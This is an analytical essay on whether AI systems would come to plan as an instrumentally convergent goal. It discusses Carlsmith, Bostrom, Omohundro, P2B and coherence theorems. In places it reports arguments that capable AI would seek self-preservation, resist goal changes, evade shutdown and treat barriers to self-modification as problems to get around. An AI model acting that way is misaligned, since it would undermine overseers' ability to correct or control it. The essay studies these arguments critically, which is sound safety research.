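# Is planning instrumentally convergent? Why more powerful AI systems might come to plan

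## What planning is, and what it means to call it instrumentally convergent

Planning means using a model of the world to choose actions for their predicted results. People plan when they organise a journey or design a bridge, and a chess program plans when it looks several moves ahead and picks the line that ends best. Many researchers expect AI systems to plan more as they grow more capable, whether their makers want them to prove theorems, run companies or write software. One reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals may end up pursuing the same things, because some things, such as money, help with almost any goal. Planning seems an obvious candidate, but the usual argument for instrumental convergence is awkward to apply to it because that argument starts from agents that already plan.

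### Planning, reflex and stored response

Suppose a woman drives to work by the same road every morning. When a dog runs out in front of the car, she brakes before she can think. This is a reflex, a fixed link between a stimulus and a movement. After years of driving this route, she turns left at the third junction without picturing where left leads or what would happen if she went straight on. The turn is a stored response, an action learned in advance and produced without predicting its results at the time. She plans only when a barrier closes the road one morning. She thinks of two other routes and estimates that the ring road will take forty minutes and the way through town thirty. Then she remembers that it is market day, adds twenty minutes to the town route, and takes the ring road.

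Her knowledge of the roads is a world model, an internal representation from which she can predict the results of actions. Thinking up the two routes and comparing their arrival times is search. Her planning horizon, which is how far ahead she considers results when choosing, is under an hour. It would be years if she were choosing where to live to shorten her future commutes.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, however that action is computed. A second driver might know nothing about the town but have memorised a list of what to do for every closed road on every day of the week. On any morning that the list covers, she may make the same turns as the first driver. The two women then follow the same policy, although only the first plans. Whether a system plans therefore depends on how it arrives at its actions, and it may be impossible to tell from a record of the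 actions alone.

### Carlsmith's definition and his cases

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) defines agentic planning in AI systems as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Such a system has a model that represents how its actions cause outcomes, and it selects actions because they lead to outcomes that rate highly by its own criteria. His central examples are human, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, and he contrasts them with pulling a hand away from a hot stove. He does not think the line between them is sharp. All complex thought consists of many simple if-then steps, so finding such steps in a behaviour does not show whether it is more like planning a trip or pulling a hand away.

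The definition is broad. An agentic planner need not maximise expected utility, plan all the time, or care about the distant future. It may consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans alone. A system that can only answer questions may qualify. Carlsmith does not require any particular algorithm either. A system counts if its behaviour fits the two parts of the definition closely enough that an observer can predict what it will do by assuming it has both.

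A memorised policy can match a planner's behaviour exactly until something new happens. If there is a road closure that nobody foresaw, a driver with a map in her head can find another route, but a driver following a list of directions can't. So "close enough" presumably has to cover unfamiliar situations, or a sufficiently long list of instructions would count as planning.

By this standard, Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as an agentic planner. He also counts MuZero, which learns its own model of a game (chess, Go, shogi or an Atari video game) in order to plan its moves. A thermostat holds a room near a set temperature reliably enough that people speak of it as trying to, but it doesn't qualify because nothing in it predicts what switching on the heating will do. Forest fires also bring about one kind of outcome quite robustly, but they don't qualify either because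 they don't predict anything.

Carlsmith was unsure whether AlphaStar and GPT-3 plan. AlphaStar plays the strategy game StarCraft, using complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play. He could not tell whether it represents the long-term consequences of its moves or does something else that produces similar play. He thought a large language model like GPT-3, which is trained to predict human-written text, might do something like planning as it generates a passage, and that the passage might not reveal it. He made these judgments in 2021. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions for the kind of agency that worries him, including planning.

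A planner can plan only about things its world model represents. AlphaGo's model covers only the Go board, so AlphaGo could not plan about its own off switch. Carlsmith uses a separate term, strategic awareness, for having a world model good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the real world. His rough test is whether the system's models would let it answer certain questions about as well as a human could, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use those models when it makes plans. Self-driving cars, as he understood them, plan without strategic awareness.

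### Why writing out a plan is not enough

A language model asked for an excellent business plan will usually write one, but Carlsmith does not count this as agentic planning. His definition requires a system to select its outputs in order to promote its objectives, and a model can describe a plan without doing that. A model trained to continue text can write "hire two salespeople in March" because similar sentences tend to follow similar prompts, without predicting anything about sales. The same text could also come from a model that searched through alternatives before writing, so the text alone doesn't show which process produced it.

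Being able to plan is also different from acting on plans. Carlsmith suggests in the later essay that a language model might be capable of certain forms of planning without a planning process driving its output. This difference matters for tests that rely on what models write. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo-3, discusses InstrumentalEval, a six-part test in which judge models score answers for reasoning associated with behaviours such as evading shutdown, hacking computer systems and running copies of oneself. A high score establishes that the model expresses such reasoning, but not that it holds a corresponding internal goal or that the behaviour would persist in other contexts. The study argues that researchers have to look inside the model to settle those questions.

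*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes "language agents", larger systems with a language model at their centre. A user gives an objective in ordinary language, the model develops a plan, the surrounding software implements the plan automatically, and feedback from the environment leads to updates. Tarsney thinks that present-day language models are not particularly agentic on their own, but that these larger systems behave agentically. Whether one of them fully satisfies Carlsmith's definition still depends on how the model arrives at its plans. If an agent carried out plausible-sounding plans without comparing where they lead, it would not be choosing them in the relevant sense.

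### Bostrom's thesis and its two halves

A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else. The best-known statement of instrumental convergence is that of the philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, who built on two papers that Stephen Omohundro had published in 2008. According to Bostrom's thesis, there are some instrumental goals whose achievement would improve an agent's prospects across many different final goals and many different situations. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five:

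- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals
- cognitive enhancement
- technological perfection
- resource acquisition

An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants decimal places of pi can both use more computers, and neither gets far if someone switches it off. The thesis covers most goals, but not all. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) note in *Artificial Intelligence* that an agent whose goal is to do nothing has less use for money or foresight. The thesis also doesn't require agents to have anything like an urge. Omohundro spoke of "drives", a word Bostrom finds misleading. Bostrom observes that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal among humans, yet nobody would normally say that people have a drive to do it. People file because they foresee the consequences of not filing.

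Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the thesis into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it, and Thorstad thinks many later writers make the same inference too quickly. Gallow makes a similar distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. According to *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, he calls the two claims the Convergent Instrumental Value Thesis and the Instrumental Convergence Thesis.

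Goal Realization can hold without Goal Pursuit because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise for them, which may not be obvious. Arguments for catastrophe also require a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit, since people who pursue money generally do not pursue world domination. That claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that agents would pursue something to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

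Applied to planning, Goal Realization is the claim that being able to plan would improve a system's chances of achieving most final goals in most situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that most systems would try to become planners, or better planners. One can accept the first claim and doubt the second, and there is a special reason to do so in the case of planning.

### The puzzle about systems that do not plan

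Planning is not on Bostrom's list. The closest item is cognitive enhancement, since an agent with better cognition should plan better. But planning is more basic to his argument, because it is part of how he defines intelligence, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His thesis applies to sufficiently intelligent agents, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons and act on them. His argument therefore uses planning to get from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. Agents pursue useful things because they can work out that those things are useful.

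Suppose a system runs entirely on stored responses, and planning would help it enormously. To acquire planning *because* it helps, the system would have to represent that acquiring it leads to better results, and act on that prediction. Those are the two parts of Carlsmith's definition, so a system that can do both is already a planner, if a crude one. A system that can't do both has no way to act on the fact that planning would be useful. The usual thesis therefore cannot by itself explain how a non-planner becomes a planner.

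Other statements of instrumental convergence contain the same condition, usually explicitly. Tarsney says that convergence lets us make predictions about an agent's behaviour if the agent is at least minimally instrumentally rational. Bales and colleagues note that the thesis relies on AI systems having goals and "goal-pursuing abilities", and suggest that this assumption may deserve further scrutiny.

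Leaving the agent's reasoning out of the thesis would avoid the difficulty, but the thesis would then imply little about planning. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, comes close to this approach. It divides all possible strategies into two classes and calls one a convergent instrumental strategy if the best policies for most simply describable goals would mostly fall in it. This definition doesn't specify how an agent computes its policy, and an agent could in principle carry out the best policy from memory, like the driver with the list. If the class consisted of policies that include an upgrade to the agent's own planning, the result would bear on planning directly, but it would still leave open how any actual system came to have such a policy.

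Planning comes in degrees, and a system that plans a little may be able to work out that it would do better if it planned more. The puzzle is therefore only about how a system that doesn't plan at all starts to. It might start by habit, for instance if it had a stored response of calling up route-finding software at every closed road. In that case, whatever gave it the habit explains why it started.

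### Three routes to a planner

There are three ways in which a system could come to plan, and each supplies a different answer to the puzzle.

Self-improvement by an agent is instrumental convergence in the strict sense. The agent has goals, plans to some extent already, and improves its planning because better planning serves those goals. Bostrom's argument from cognitive enhancement is about this kind of case. It assumes an agent that already plans, so it could at most explain how weak planners become strong ones.

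Training can select for planning without any agent recognising that planning is useful. A training process adjusts a system to perform better, so if internal planning improves performance, the process may favour it even if neither the system nor its developers intended it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) compares instrumental convergence to convergent evolution in biology, in which similar features such as flight evolve independently. The analogy seems to fit training better than self-improvement, because wings evolved without any animal deciding that they would be useful. This route to planning doesn't require Goal Pursuit. It depends on whether planning scores better in training than the alternatives and whether training can find it.

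When developers design a system to plan, they do the means-ends reasoning themselves. They want systems that can carry out complicated tasks, judge that planning is a means to this, and build it in. Tarsney thinks it is debatable whether a sufficiently capable system must be an agent, but thinks people will probably choose to create increasingly agentic ones. Bales and colleagues cite an early attempt, Auto-GPT, which gave ChatGPT internet access and other interactive capabilities. They also report the contrary view of K. Eric Drexler, who argues that advanced AI systems without goals of this kind are both possible and desirable.

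The routes can combine. Developers might build a weak planner, training might strengthen it, and the planner might later try to improve itself. But the routes depend on different conditions, so an objection to one may not apply to the others. Even if we proved that rational agents value better planning, we would know little about what training will favour, and training could still produce a planner at a company that had decided not to build one.

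Whether planning is instrumentally convergent matters because the main arguments that AI systems will seek power assume that those systems plan. An agent seeks power now to achieve something later, so it has to foresee that power will help. Carlsmith therefore restricts his hypothesis about power to strategic, intelligent agents "engaging in suitable types of planning". He writes that it would be a substantial source of comfort if capable systems with planning and strategic awareness turned out not to be uniquely useful for the tasks people want AI to do.

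## Why an agent with goals would want to plan better

Suppose the driver at the closed road notices that her guesses about traffic are usually wrong. Better guesses would get her to work sooner, and they would help just as much on a trip to an airport or a football match. The self-improvement route generalises from cases like hers. An agent will probably get more of whatever it wants if it predicts more accurately and compares more options, so it has a reason to become a better planner.

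### Omohundro's argument from self-improvement

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. He developed the same idea in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) and compressed it into a ten-minute conference talk in March 2008, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The order of the steps is clearest in the talk:

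1. An intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. Once the system is powerful enough, its possible actions include changing its own software and hardware.
3. Such a change affects everything the system does afterwards. If it finds a faster algorithm or a better way of learning, it performs better from then on.
4. The system can model the future effects of its actions, at least to some extent, so it can recognise that the change would pay.
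5. The system will therefore try to improve itself.

Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Playing one good game gets it one more win, but doubling the speed of its search makes it play better in every later game. The more games it has left, the more that improvement is worth.

Omohundro recognised that step 5 is also dangerous. A modification that subtly changed the system's goals would do harm, judged by its current goals, for as long as a good modification would help. He therefore expected such systems to study their own workings in detail before changing anything, and to state their goals explicitly so that later modifications would serve the same goals.

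Omohundro thought the improvements would lead to the rational agent of economics, which gives each possible outcome a probability and a utility and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. An agent that does not choose this way can waste resources by its own standards, for instance by travelling in circles among three cities because it prefers each one to the last. Business competition and natural selection penalize only the irrationalities that others currently exploit. A system that examines its own structure could look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and Omohundro thought it would want to remove them all if doing so did not take too many resources.

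This comes close to saying that self-improvement ends in planning. But the theorem Omohundro relies on shows only that a rational agent behaves *as if* it were maximising expected utility, and a large enough table of stored responses could in principle do that without planning. He assumes planning at step 4, so his conclusion is that a system which already does some planning will want to do more.

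Omohundro's 2007 paper on self-improvement lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. The efficiency drive is the closest to planning, since it includes improving algorithms and choosing which memories to keep. He later restated the case on his website, Self-Aware Systems, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), which starts from the observation that most goals require physical and computational resources. In Thorstad's terms, that observation supports Goal Realization, but to call the result a drive is to assert Goal Pursuit.

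### What "sufficiently powerful" assumes

Omohundro (2008) claims that his arguments apply to neural networks, genetic algorithms, theorem provers and several other kinds of AI system, as long as they are "sufficiently powerful". If this were true of power in the ordinary sense, it would be a remarkable result, because a system built in any of these ways would start to improve itself once it had enough computing power.

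That claim is hard to apply to chess programs. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers defined. The program searches through legal moves, and with unlimited computing power it could search the entire game and play perfectly. But none of the positions it examined would represent buying a faster computer or preventing someone from switching it off. The essay concludes that such a program cannot, by definition, behave as Omohundro predicts.

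This seems right about ordinary chess programs, and it shows that extra computing power is not enough. It doesn't show much about Omohundro's robot, which acts in the physical world and could in principle represent its own circuits. Responsible Intelligent Systems itself raises the obvious objection, which concerns algorithms with a larger search space. A system that can write and run programs might have the goal of winning at chess and be able to replace its own chess engine, in which case it could consider self-improvement as it would any other action.

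So "sufficiently powerful" has to mean something like "able to represent itself, predict the effects of changing itself, and act on those predictions". This makes the argument much more plausible, but a system that fits this description already does a good deal of planning, so the complaint that the phrase hides the conclusion is partly fair. The claim now covers general planners of any architecture rather than all systems, and it leaves open whether a given architecture will ever produce one. It still has content, because weak general planners might have had no reason to become strong ones.

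### What better thinking is worth

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions, which makes the agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He therefore expects many types of agent to pursue cognitive enhancement as an instrumental goal. For similar reasons, he expects agents to value many kinds of information.

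Decision theorists measure the value of information by comparing the best an agent can expect to do with it and without it. If *s* is the state of the world, *a* is an action and *U* is how good the result is for the agent, the value of learning *s* before choosing is:

Value of information = E[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

E is the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the agent learns the state and then picks the best action for it. In the second, it has to pick one action for all the states.

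The driver in the earlier example needs 40 minutes by the ring road and 30 through town, or 50 through town when there is a market. Suppose she knows the market is on two of her five working days but can't remember which. The town route takes 38 minutes on average, so she should drive through town. If she looked up the market days, she could take the ring road on those days and drive through town on the other three, for an average of 34 minutes. The information therefore saves her four minutes on average, so she should look it up if that takes one minute but not if it takes five.

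The value of information in this model is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. It is zero if nothing the agent could learn would change its choice. If the market added only five minutes to the town route, the driver would go through town every day and would have no use for a calendar. Bostrom adds that the model's idealisations often fail. The model assumes that the agent doesn't value knowledge, or ignorance, for its own sake, and that other agents cannot see into its mind. A bank clerk may be better off if robbers know she doesn't have the combination to the safe, because they then have no reason to threaten her.

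We can value better planning in the same way, by how much better an agent's decisions would turn out with the improvement than without it. But this value can be negative. The guarantee that it never is holds only if the agent makes the best possible use of what it knows, and a real planner may not. If the driver's idea of the town is badly wrong, an hour of careful thought may lead her to a worse route than her first guess.

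### When an agent should stay as it is

Bostrom gives several exceptions himself. Thinking and learning take time and effort, and knowledge takes up storage, so an agent may prefer to have less intelligence and knowledge. An agent with reliable expert advice may be indifferent to having its own. Some agents have final goals that include not knowing certain things, just as someone reading a detective novel may not want to know the ending. Others may stay ignorant to make a commitment credible, or because someone else prefers them ignorant. He notes that all these reasons are common in human life.

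Bostrom also mentions the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, since it needs less complex information processing once it has stopped moving. The larva presumably doesn't work out that its brain has become a waste of energy. Evolution produced this behavior, so the sea squirt is better evidence about selection than about what agents decide. But the same reasoning would apply to an agent that could decide, because planning is worth the resources it uses while the agent still has important choices to make.

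These exceptions are consistent with Bostrom's view, since he doesn't claim that every agent would always want to plan better. Most of them imply that an agent will keep improving until the next improvement would hinder its goal more than help it. That point depends on the goal. At one extreme, Bostrom thinks a rational agent would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement if it had fairly unbounded goals and was in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it prefers. By contrast, a system that sorts a fixed number of letters each day might stop improving almost at once.

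Expert advice is a less clear case than the others. An agent that relies on a good adviser does less planning itself, but its actions still depend on somebody's planning. It also has to judge which adviser to trust and what to ask.

### P2B: planning to plan better

In 2021 the AI researchers Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that planning better is the instrumentally convergent goal, and that the familiar ones are special cases of it. The proposal appeared in *Agency*, a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Under their maxim, a planner should bring about more or better planners for its current goal. They call the maxim P2B, short for "Plan to P2B Better". The abbreviation contains itself because a planner that follows the maxim will also plan how to follow it better.

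Their everyday example is a man walking through a building while looking at his phone. He glances up to see where the door handle is. With that information he can better choose when to reach for it, so the glance has improved his planning even though it didn't open the door.

Kumar and Kokotajlo call the general mechanism passing the buck. If no obvious action would achieve the goal now, a planner can leave the job to something else, usually its own future self. It can act now so that the future planner is closer to the goal or can approach it faster. On this account, convergent instrumental goals are ways of passing the buck that work for almost any goal. The account also covers Bostrom's agent with reliable expert advice, because an adviser is another planner working for the same goal.

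The table applies this derivation to Bostrom's five goals, for an agent that makes paperclips. The last column shows how each goal would be useful even if the agent's planning never improved.

| Instrumental goal | How it leads to better planning later | What it does without better planning |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The agent itself is the likeliest planner to be working on paperclips tomorrow | Keeps the machinery running |
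| Goal-content integrity | Tomorrow's planner will still be planning for paperclips | Keeps the machinery making paperclips |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better predictions and more options compared | Very little |
| Technological perfection | Faster algorithms and better instruments | A better press turns out more paperclips |
| Resource acquisition | More computers to plan with | Steel becomes paperclips |

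### Is P2B more than a relabelling?

The last column counts against the claim that all these goals are really about planning. A paperclip maker wants steel mainly because it can be made into paperclips. Kumar and Kokotajlo can reply that having the steel puts a future planner closer to the goal, which is part of what they mean by "better". But by that definition, anything that helps with a goal produces a better planner, so the derivation can't fail. One reader of the post objected that we could just as easily say that better planning serves resource acquisition, because planning lets an agent use resources it otherwise couldn't.

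Their definition of planning is also broad. It includes carrying out the plan, as well as collections of rules of thumb that approximate what a planner would do. A second reader objected to the claim that convergent goals all work through planning, using the example of a machine that follows the best possible policy from memory. Such a machine would gather steel and avoid destruction, but it could not improve its planning in the usual sense because it does none. A third reader replied that the machine does plan under the broad definition, because it behaves like a planner. The claim then holds, but the definition no longer separates planning from stored responses, and that distinction is needed to judge whether AI systems will come to plan.

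Kumar and Kokotajlo concede most of this. They accept that the claim may be true by definition, and defend P2B as a useful frame for thinking about agency rather than as an interesting result. They also respond to the worry that an agent might prepare forever. They say a planner should take actions that lead directly to its goal whenever there are obvious ones, and follow the maxim otherwise.

If "better planning" means something narrower, such as more accurate predictions, a wider choice of actions and a better use of thinking time, then P2B covers less but is more informative. It still covers gathering information, acquiring computers and consulting advisers. It also leads to the falsifiable claim that planning corrects itself. A planner with a poor world model can notice that its predictions keep failing and set out to gather data, while a stored response has no comparable way to repair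 itself. I think this is the substantive part of the argument, but it is limited because the planner has to notice that its model is at fault, and a driver who blames every delay on bad luck won't see that she needs a map.

### Levels of agency and chain reactions

A later post in the sequence places planning in a loose hierarchy of ways to choose actions:

1. Do what worked for your ancestors.
2. Do what worked for you in the past.
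3. Do what worked for others like you in similar situations.
4. Do what worked in your head when you imagined various plans.
5. Learn from experience which ways of thinking work.
6. Learn ways of thinking from other people's example, or by imagining how they would turn out.

Kokotajlo suggests that each level requires more computation than the one below it but is more powerful and general. An animal that swims towards warmth because its ancestors did is at level 1. Planning begins at level 4. A realistic agent would move between levels, as people do when they brush their teeth without considering alternatives.

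An agent at level 5 of the hierarchy might come to plan further ahead simply because doing so had gone well before, without predicting that it would. Only at level 6 can an agent improve its own planning because it foresees that better planning will serve its goals, which is what instrumental convergence in the strict sense requires. But Kokotajlo accepts that a level 3 system that copies successful planners could gather resources much as they do. He expects it to fall behind where there is nobody good to copy.

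He compares agents to fire. Fire uses heat, fuel and oxygen to produce more heat, which ignites more fuel. He defines an agent as a planner that has started a similar chain reaction, in which it uses data, money and power to get more of them and to plan better with what it gets. He contrasts fire with the reaction between baking soda and vinegar, which needs those particular ingredients and soon stops. He thinks the loop of sensing, learning and planning resembles fire because it can feed on many different things.

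Whether an agent's improvements in planning sustain themselves or die out depends on how much each one contributes to the next, which the P2B maxim doesn't specify. Suppose each improvement makes possible another that is *r* times as large. If *r* is one half, an initial gain of 10 points leads to 5 more, then 2.5, and the total never exceeds 20. If *r* is 1 or more, each gain is at least as large as the last for as long as *r* stays that high. In either case, the agent has a reason to make every improvement that is worth the effort. So even if P2B is right that planners want to plan better, it doesn't follow that they will become enormously better at it.

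Kokotajlo's last argument is about why such agents would be powerful. He compares them to vehicles. It is usually better to move cargo with a machine that moves itself and carries the cargo in a compartment than to lay conveyor belts between every pair of places. Similarly, he argues, the best strategy for a sufficiently difficult goal is to build an agent that carries the goal along while it accumulates knowledge and resources, then spends them on the goal near the end. The argument is an analogy with a technology already known to have succeeded. He acknowledges that the claim is empirical and that in some possible worlds conveyor belts would have been the better choice. He calls the theory "a beta version at best", with nothing like a proof or a decisive study behind it.

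### What the route requires

To improve its planning this way, an agent must already plan, and it must be able to plan about itself, which AlphaGo cannot do. It also needs some idea of which change would help. A person, for example, can know that better judgement would improve her life without knowing how to get it.

Improving how it plans is worth the effort only if an agent's goal lasts long enough for the benefits to exceed that effort. Suppose the driver could spend an hour copying all the market dates into her phone, which would save her four minutes each time the road closed. She would need fifteen closures to recover the hour, which would take more than a year if the road closed once a month. An agent that considers results only up to an hour ahead would never copy the dates, and neither would an agent that has to finish one short task and then stop. A quick improvement, such as glancing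 at a sign, could still be worthwhile for either.

This condition matters because AI systems may not have typical goals. Bales and colleagues report Ben Goertzel's observation that people's intentions and training methods will probably constrain the goals of future systems. We therefore need to know whether an instrumental goal helps with the final goals that AI systems will actually have. If developers mostly give their systems brief, self-contained tasks, a thesis about most possible goals could be true but have little bearing on those systems.

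The agent must also be able to change itself or get help from outside. Omohundro considered this condition easy to satisfy. If programmers denied a system access to its own code, he expected it to treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion against changing itself, he thought it might build other agents to do the computations it could not. He also observed that people can hardly change their hardware and don't understand their mental "machine code", yet have invented cognitive behavioural therapy, drugs and exercises to improve themselves. This suggests that an agent can gain a good deal without rewriting itself. His prediction about barriers is less secure, because it assumes the system can find a way around them, and a planner weak enough to need the improvement may not be able to.

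### Salib's objection

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, has argued that AI systems may avoid improving themselves. As Bales and colleagues summarise his argument, an AI may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, and may therefore see self-improvement as a risk. Becoming more capable and keeping one's present goals are both standard convergent goals, but a change that serves the first may endanger the second.

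How serious the conflict is depends on how much the agent stands to gain from improving. Suppose it has a probability *p* of achieving its goal as it is, and a higher probability *p′* if it improves and keeps the goal. Let *q* be the probability that the goal survives the improvement, and assume the worst case, in which a successor with a different goal never achieves the original one. Improvement is then worthwhile only if *q* × *p′* is greater than *p*. An agent that could raise its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.9 should accept the risk if its goal has more than a one-in-three chance of surviving. If its chance of success were already 0.8, the same improvement to 0.9 would be worthwhile only if the goal's chance of surviving were above about 0.89.

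Salib's objection is therefore strongest for agents that are already doing well and weakest for those that would otherwise probably fail. Competition can move an agent from the first group to the second. If a rival's improvements would reduce an agent's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3, the agent might accept a change that it would previously have refused.

Omohundro anticipated this danger and answered that systems would study themselves closely and make their goals explicit before changing anything. This answer works only if a system can learn its goals by studying itself. Engineers cannot currently read a large neural network's goals from its parameters, and an AI of roughly human ability might be no better at reading its own. It would then have a reason to work on that problem before changing itself, and doing so would require it to try to understand and predict more.

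Changing goals is also not always a loss by the agent's own standards. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child even though they expect to come to value the child in a way they don't yet. An agent might likewise adopt a new final goal to make a promise credible. These are special cases, and they don't help an agent that cares only about paperclips and cannot tell what its successor will care about. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whose work Bales and colleagues also discuss, argue that a system with a rich enough kind of general intelligence would reflect on its goals and might not keep the ones it started with. If they are right, an agent that foresaw this would have a further reason to stop short of that kind of intelligence.

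The risk depends heavily on the kind of improvement. Retraining a neural network or building a new one could change its goals in ways that nobody can check. Looking up the market days changes little about the driver except what she knows, and buying a satnav doesn't make her want to go somewhere else. An agent that took Salib's warning seriously could still plan better by gathering information, keeping better notes, using calculators and renting more computing power. It might even have refused to rewrite itself because it planned well enough to see the danger.

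## What the theorems say about rationality, world models and planning

The self-improvement argument starts from an agent that already plans. It would cover many more systems if planning followed from something weaker, such as not wasting money or succeeding at a wide range of tasks. Philosophers and computer scientists have proved several theorems that seem to come close to showing this, but most are about an agent's policy, and two agents can follow the same policy even if only one of them plans.

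### The money pump

A coherence argument tries to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose things it values. The usual illustration is a money pump. Omohundro's example of travelling in circles among three cities is also a coherence argument, and Bales and colleagues list such arguments among the reasons for expecting AI systems to pursue goals.

Suppose an agent has an apple and ten coins. It prefers a banana to an apple, a cherry to a banana, and an apple to a cherry, and it will pay a coin to swap a fruit for one it prefers. A trader gives it a banana for the apple and one coin, then a cherry for the banana and one coin, then the apple for the cherry and one coin. The agent now has its apple back and seven coins, and after two more rounds it has the apple and one coin.

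The agent could avoid this by dropping the cycle from its preferences. If it liked cherries best, bananas second and apples least, it would pay two coins for the cherry and refuse the third offer. A fixed rule against trading would also protect it. The agent would keep its apple and all ten coins, and it could follow the rule without predicting anything.

Looking ahead can also help, even if the agent's preferences stay the same. Suppose the agent knows that the trader will make only these three offers and will leave after any refusal. It can work out that if it held the cherry, it would pay for the apple. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with an apple and seven coins, and it would rather keep the banana and nine coins. So it takes the first trade, refuses the second, and is happy with the result.

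Only this last method involves planning, and it doesn't always work. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* that a persistent trader can exploit even an agent that looks ahead. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a pump that takes the agent's money at the start. For the agent with the apple, it could run like this:

1. The trader offers to go away for good in return for one coin.
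2. If the agent doesn't pay, the trader offers the cherry for the apple, free of charge.
3. If the agent refuses that, the trader offers the banana for the apple, also free.

The agent reasons backwards. At step 3 it would swap the apple for the banana, so at step 2 it would be choosing between the cherry and the banana, and it would take the cherry. At step 1 it is therefore choosing between the cherry and the apple, and it prefers the apple by enough to pay a coin. It pays a coin to keep an apple that it could have kept for free by refusing both swaps. The agent with the rule against trading keeps both the apple and the coin.

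So the money pump gives an agent a reason to have consistent preferences, or something else that prevents the same losses. A stored response can prevent these losses as well as planning can, and it does better in Gustafsson's pump.

### From coherence to AI systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made the best-known case for applying this to AI in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He argues that an agent whose choices don't fit any consistent set of utilities and probabilities is giving up something it could have had without sacrificing its other aims. He expects whatever makes a system very capable to remove such mistakes, at least those humans can notice. A sufficiently advanced system would then look to us like an agent that maximises expected utility.

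"Look to us like" is a claim about behaviour, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out how little it rules out. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to all others. We can construct such a function for any policy. To get anything like goal pursuit from coherence, we also have to assume that the system cares about outcomes in the world and not merely about its own movements, which the theorems don't establish.

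In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley objected to the other half of the argument. He denied that the theorems people usually cite show that agents must maximise expected utility or else lose out by their own standards. One of his main examples is an agent that has no preference between some pairs of things but does not regard them as equally good. Suppose it prefers apple pie with cream to plain apple pie, but cannot rank either against a novel. It might swap the pie with cream for the novel, then the novel for a plain pie, and end up worse off. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing anything the agent likes less than an option it has already turned down, which blocks the second swap. To follow this policy, the agent has to remember what it gave up, but it does not have to foresee anything.

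In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Adam Bales also concludes that even if advanced AI will avoid exploitation, it doesn't follow that it will act as if it were maximising expected utility. He thinks the way this argument fails can still teach us something about how to model such systems.

Even if Yudkowsky is right, it would not follow that a system plans, because a table of stored responses could make the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser without planning.

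### What random desires would favour

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* studies rationality using probability instead of exploitation. He considers a rational agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether its rationality makes some choices more likely than others. He finds that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that provide more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other things on Bostrom's list, including self-improvement.

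A small calculation shows how a bias towards leaving less to chance can arise. Suppose the agent has three options. One leads to an outcome it can foresee exactly, and each of the others is a coin toss between two further outcomes. The agent's desire for each of the five outcomes is a separate random draw from the same bell curve. A coin toss is worth the average of two draws, so it is less likely than the certain option to be very good or very bad. The certain option is the best of the three about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for each coin toss. It is also more often the worst, but that doesn't matter because the agent only takes the best.

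A bias towards leaving less to chance need not favour planning. A driver who looks up the market days leaves less of her journey to chance than one who guesses, but an agent can also leave little to chance without planning much, for instance by staying in an empty room. The bias is also small in this example, and it disappears if there are only two options. More importantly, Gallow calculates what an agent would tend to choose if it already ranks its options by their expected results. This doesn't explain how a system might come to rank them that way.

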